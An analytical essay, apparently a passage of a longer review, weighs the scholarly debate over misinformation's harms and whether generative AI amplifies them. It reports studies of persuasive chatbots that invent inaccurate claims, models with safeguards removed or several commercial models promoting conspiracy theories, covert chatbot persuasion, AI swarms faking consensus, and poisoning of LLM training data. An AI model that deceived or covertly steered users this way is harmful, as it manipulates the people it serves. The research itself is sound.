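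Mercier was relying on a study of the United States, while van der Linden was thinking mainly of Britain. Undark's fact-checkers confirmed that MMR vaccination fell in the United Kingdom after the paper, and that Americans made more claims of vaccine injury. Van der Linden was therefore right that vaccination fell in Britain, but the fact check gave no figures to show whether the drop was massive. It also did not contradict Mercier's claim about American vaccination rates.

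But stable American rates don't show that the false claim was harmless. According to Undark, American coverage grew after the retraction, when reporters had good reason to present the claim as discredited. American states also require the measles vaccine for school, with various exemptions, and Britain doesn't, so worried American parents were less free to refuse it than British parents were.

Van der Linden and colleagues cite a quasi-experiment from Italy, a study comparing groups whose exposure differed for reasons the researchers did not control. It found that media coverage of the false link between the MMR vaccine and autism reduced childhood immunisation. This is some of the best evidence that misinformation can change behaviour, because the study measured vaccinations rather than answers to a questionnaire.

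Mercier argues more generally that people reject vaccines by default, since it takes great trust to let someone inject a healthy baby with material derived from a disease. On this view, researchers should explain why most parents accept vaccination, and misinformation merely supplies reasons to those who don't. Van der Linden said he had felt such doubts when his children were vaccinated. But if acceptance depends on trust overcoming a natural reluctance, a false story that damages trust could do real harm, even to parents who had no previous objection.

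### Symptom or cause?

Altay and Mercier see mistrust behind both false beliefs and harmful behaviour. Mistrust alone could produce a strong correlation between the two. Imagine 500 people who distrust doctors and 500 who trust them. Among the distrustful, 60 percent believe a false claim about a vaccine and 40 percent refuse the vaccine. Among the trusting, 10 percent believe the claim and 5 percent refuse the vaccine. Within each group, believers refuse at the same rate as non-believers. Overall, 35 percent of believers refuse, compared with 16 percent of non-believers, even though believing the claim changed nobody's decision.

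Researchers can test this explanation by comparing people with equal levels of trust. In October 2025, van der Linden promoted a paper that did this. Summarising it on social media, he wrote that misinformation and distrust "independently" predict vaccine denial, and that high trust doesn't protect people from the effect of misinformation (van der Linden, 2025). He concluded that misinformation is "a disease of its own". In the imaginary example, this would mean that believers refused more often than non-believers even within the trusting group.

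The result counts against the simplest version of the skeptics' theory, in which distrust explains everything, but it doesn't establish that misinformation causes refusal. Survey questions measure trust imperfectly, so some of the influence of distrust can look like an influence of misinformation. People who have already decided against a vaccine may also look for claims that justify the decision. And if a study measures belief in misinformation rather than exposure to it, a link with refusal is hardly surprising, because believing that a vaccine is dangerous is very close to deciding not to take it.

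Even if misinformation is a symptom, it can also be a cause. Tay and colleagues' *Thinking clearly about misinformation* gives the example of polarization that makes people more susceptible to falsehoods, which then deepen the polarization. The useful test is whether people would have acted differently without the misinformation if everything else had stayed the same.

Van der Linden asked Mercier why people would have stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021 without a conspiracy theory about a stolen election. Mercier replied that the rioters already had strong beliefs about Trump and chose media that confirmed them. He said some outlets had suggested even before the vote that a defeat would mean fraud, because their audiences wanted to hear it.

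The answer depends on whether one imagines removing fake news websites or the claim that the election was stolen. The crowd would probably have gathered without the websites, because Trump was making the same claim to large audiences on television and social media. If nobody had made the claim, his supporters would still have been angry, but with no supposedly stolen election to reverse, they would have had much less reason to be at the Capitol on the day Congress certified the result. Mercier may be right that people in conflict invent grievances unprompted, but thousands of them seem less likely to invent the same one and act on it together. Anna Rothschild, the podcast's co-host, made a similar point when she said that specific misinformation had "kind of organized them".

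Altay and his co-authors allow for this in their 2023 review. They say the harm done by partisan mainstream media, where politicians routinely spread misinformation, is well documented.

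## Does generative AI make the threat greater?

The skeptics argue that lying was already easy, so generative AI should change little by making it easier. Donald Trump, for example, did not need AI to tell millions of people that he had won the 2020 election.

### Quantity, quality and personalization

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier considered the fears that AI would produce more misinformation, make it more convincing, and tailor it to each reader. On the first, they reasoned that extra supply raises consumption only if people want misinformation they can't already find. Plenty is available online for free, but the average user reads very little of it. Those who read a lot seek it out, and they tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans. Conspiracy theories are easy to find everywhere but more popular in more corrupt countries. People also have limited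 attention, so new falsehoods mostly have to compete with old ones.

On quality, they pointed out that Photoshop has long made convincing fakes possible, but many people who spread misinformation still put a false caption on a real photograph. Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, added that a video's source matters more than its production quality. A poor phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a slick one from an unknown account, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it. Later research partly supports them. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* summarises a 2026 meta-analysis of 24 publications, which found that people had grown more sceptical of deepfakes and other visual fakes over time. But people in more recent studies rated AI-written text as more accurate and credible than people in earlier studies had.

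The third fear was that AI would make misinformation more personalized. Simon, Altay and Mercier replied that tailored political advertising has small effects at best, and that AI doesn't make it easier to reach people with a message. They also said that language models held no direct information about their users. That is out of date, and Simon and Altay acknowledged that ChatGPT and Gemini had begun to remember users' preferences.

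### The 20-to-100 claim

Simon, Altay and Mercier also argued that AI helps journalists as well as liars. They wrote that for AI to benefit misinformation more than reliable content overall, it would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content. They took the figure from the earlier simulation by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier and didn't show the arithmetic, but it follows from the estimate that misinformation makes up 1 to 5 percent of news.

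Let m be the share of misinformation in the news people see. Suppose AI raises the proportion of misinformation that people accept by a percentage points, and the proportion of reliable news that they accept by b points. The additional false items outnumber the additional true ones if:

ma > (1 − m)b, or a/b > (1 − m)/m

If misinformation makes up 5 percent of the news, the ratio of reliable news to misinformation is 19, or about 20. At 1 percent, it is 99, or about 100. If the share were 20 percent, the ratio would be only 4. Someone who saw 100 items would then see 80 true ones and 20 false ones. A one-point rise in their acceptance of reliable news would add 0.8 accepted true items, and it would take a four-point rise in their acceptance of misinformation to add as many false ones.

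The result also depends on what "appeal" means. If AI increases acceptance by a percentage of its starting level, the starting levels also affect the result. The simulation assumed that people accept 60 percent of reliable news and 30 percent of misinformation, and this two-to-one difference doubles every ratio.

| Misinformation's share of news | Required ratio, rises in percentage points | Required ratio, rises relative to starting level |
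|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 198 |
| 5% | 19 | 38 |
| 20% | 4 | 8 |

People who worry about the quantity of misinformation dispute the calculation's assumption that AI leaves its share unchanged. Like the simulation, the calculation also treats every item as equally important. Its result is an average. For someone who gets half their news from unreliable sources, the ratio is 1, and AI could make such people worse informed even while improving the average.

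Simon and Altay have since conceded that cheaper production probably benefits misinformation producers proportionally more than news organisations. News organisations can already afford good production, and they have reputations to protect, while someone who fabricates stories has little to lose. Simon and Altay didn't estimate the size of this advantage, and they still thought it would matter little in elections because higher quality doesn't create demand.

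### Faking a consensus

Van der Linden and 21 co-authors describe a different danger in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* published in January 2026. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities and memories over time and work towards a shared goal. The accounts vary what they write, adapt to the responses they get and need little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts often gave themselves away by posting the same text at the same time.

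A swarm could mislead people without writing any persuasive messages, because people reasonably treat agreement among strangers as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and assumes that other people are twice as likely to endorse it if it is true. One endorsement makes the odds 2 to 1. Five independent endorsements make them 2⁵, or 32 to 1, which is a probability of about 97 percent. But if one operator runs all five accounts and would have posted the claim whether or not it was true, the odds should stay at 1 to 1. The reader's only mistake is assuming that the endorsements are independent.

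A swarm of AI-run accounts poses a difficulty for Mercier's theory of open vigilance, in which people protect themselves partly by judging who is speaking. Wary readers may ignore strangers, but the swarm's accounts could spend months in a community before they push a claim. The 20-to-100 calculation doesn't cover this case, because it is based on the appeal of separate items.

The skeptics can point to the Twitter campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this result but attribute it partly to the cost and slowness of human labour. They expect AI agents to map social networks, find receptive communities and test thousands of variations. A skeptic would answer that those communities already wanted the message.

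Most of this is prediction. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms "conditional claims that may materialize", and they name trends that could reduce them, including a move to smaller online communities and greater reliance on verified outlets. But they have evidence that deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit. The network seems to be aimed mainly at the software that collects training data for language models. If that worked, false claims would reach people through chatbots, and researchers who count visits to untrustworthy sites would miss them.

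Swarms could also harass journalists and officials until they withdrew from public life. The skeptics' arguments about demand and persuasion don't apply to this danger, because the harassment could succeed even if no onlooker believed any of it.

### The 2024 elections

Nearly half the world's population could vote in the 2023–2024 election cycle, and many commentators predicted that AI would do serious damage. Simon and Altay concluded that it did not, and that politicians' willingness to lie and break norms mattered much more. They had expected this because elections are hard to influence by any means. The 2024 American election cycle cost more than $15 billion, yet a well-known meta-analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that the average persuasive effect of campaign contact and advertising in general elections is zero.

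The 2024 record is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but weaker evidence against small effects. In another experiment that Simon and Altay cite, researchers ran an eight-month advertising campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters, and they needed a sample of roughly that size to distinguish its small effects on turnout from zero. Without an experiment on that scale, observers would have missed a similar effect from AI content. A successful covert operation might also leave no evidence for them to find.

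### Chatbots that argue back

Chatbots let their audience argue back, unlike advertisements and speeches. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes. Adults in Britain rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 language models that tried to change their view, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

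The average chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message when GPT-4o wrote both, and 52 percent more with GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. For the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

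Personalization added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one point, as the skeptics had expected. Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. But in the most persuasive conditions, about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to fabricate information did no better than one told simply to use facts.

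Chatbots also influenced voters in real campaigns. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* by David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, in which people discussed the candidates in a national election with a chatbot they knew was an AI. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in earlier elections. A chatbot supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points.

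By 2026 chatbots were also out-persuading skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested them against elite debaters, including four world champions. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) puts the AI's advantage over debaters and professional canvassers at about five points.

The 2023 article predicted "at best modest effects", but these experiments found larger ones among people who talked with a chatbot. It also set aside as "entirely speculative" the idea that chatbots might form relationships with people and then mislead them. None of these experiments tested long relationships, but nine minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot was enough to shift people's opinions.

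Part of the effect comes from the experimental setting. Judging by the figures for GPT-4o, its written message alone moved people by about seven points, far more than campaign messages usually achieve outside a study. A participant who has agreed to read a text and answers questions about it right after is a much better audience than someone scrolling through a feed.

### Do true arguments have an advantage?

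If people can tell good arguments from bad ones, persuasive chatbots should on balance favour the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and talked with a model that argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that was not statistically significant. The ordinary version had similar effects.

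This evidence only partly supports open vigilance. People did respond to reasons, as Mercier would expect. *Just the Facts*, another 2026 study, also supports this. It removed the instruction to persuade and had the model provide only relevant facts and counterarguments, and belief in conspiracy theories still fell by 11.6 points. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken the effect either. But people can't easily check an unfamiliar claim in the middle of a conversation, so a chatbot can exploit their openness to evidence by inventing some.

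The experiments by Costello and colleagues also gave some support to the skeptics. Arguing against a conspiracy theory was more likely to change people's minds by a very large amount than arguing for it, and a later correction more than reversed the false beliefs. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the effect of its arguments for conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points, while the effect of its arguments against them stayed at 11.0. GPT-4o still misled some people by selecting and arranging true facts.

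Safeguards differed widely between companies. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, whereas Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied.

Participants' willingness to post changed less evenly than their beliefs did. After a debunking conversation, the proportion who said they would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points. Conversations that promoted the theory raised that proportion by no more than nine points with any model. This matters for van der Linden's account of contagion, because a belief that people keep to themselves doesn't spread. The posts were hypothetical, though, and all the participants started out unsure.

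Van der Linden co-wrote a study that tested whether AI can help counter election rumours, *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 5,432 registered American voters shortly before the 2024 election. Some read an article or talked with a chatbot that refuted rumours about voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls, using material that GPT-4o had written. Others got AI-written material on neutral topics. Everyone then read real articles that spread the rumours.

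The prebunking lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was 0.20 points when the researchers contacted participants again after the election. The prebunking also lowered belief by nearly half a point in rumours it hadn't mentioned. Trust in the national election rose by 0.16 points at first, but the difference after the election was too small to distinguish from zero.

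The study confirms the skeptics' point that AI can help accurate information as well as false information. It can't show whether AI helps one more than the other, and it didn't compare AI with human writers. Articles reduced belief in the rumours about as well as chatbots did, but few participants received an article, so the study could have missed a small difference. If a short text is enough, health and election authorities could produce prebunks cheaply, but they would still have to get people to read them.

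### Getting people to listen

Felix Simon, who co-wrote both of the skeptics' main papers on AI, answered the chatbot experiments in September 2026 in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026). He accepts that AI persuasion is real, but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says it is much harder to get someone's attention. He keeps the core of the 2023 argument but is less confident that persuasion itself will remain difficult.

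Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, combined two survey experiments with a simulation to account for both steps of persuasion, receiving a message and accepting it. According to Simon, they estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A chatbot can produce arguments for almost nothing, but a campaign using one would still spend about half to three-quarters as much as a traditional campaign to persuade each voter.

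Companies that run popular chatbots already have people's attention, so they could try to persuade users without paying to reach them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

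The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate.

This is the best evidence for the skeptics' position on reach, because it used a setting where covert persuasion might happen. But the result depends on both how often the subject came up and how well the chatbot argued when it did. A chatbot that kept steering the conversation towards politics might have more effect, or it might annoy people into leaving. An effect of one point could also matter if it applied to tens of millions of users.

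Tadepalli argues more broadly that persuasion on the scale the experiments suggest has not appeared in the real world. That counts against large effects, though covert influence would be hard to observe. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) also predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce. It makes an exception for governments that control the development of AI and could build their preferred narratives into it. People who consult such a system about everyday matters would encounter those narratives without looking for them. Eight weeks of arguments about one economic policy can't show what years of such exposure would do.
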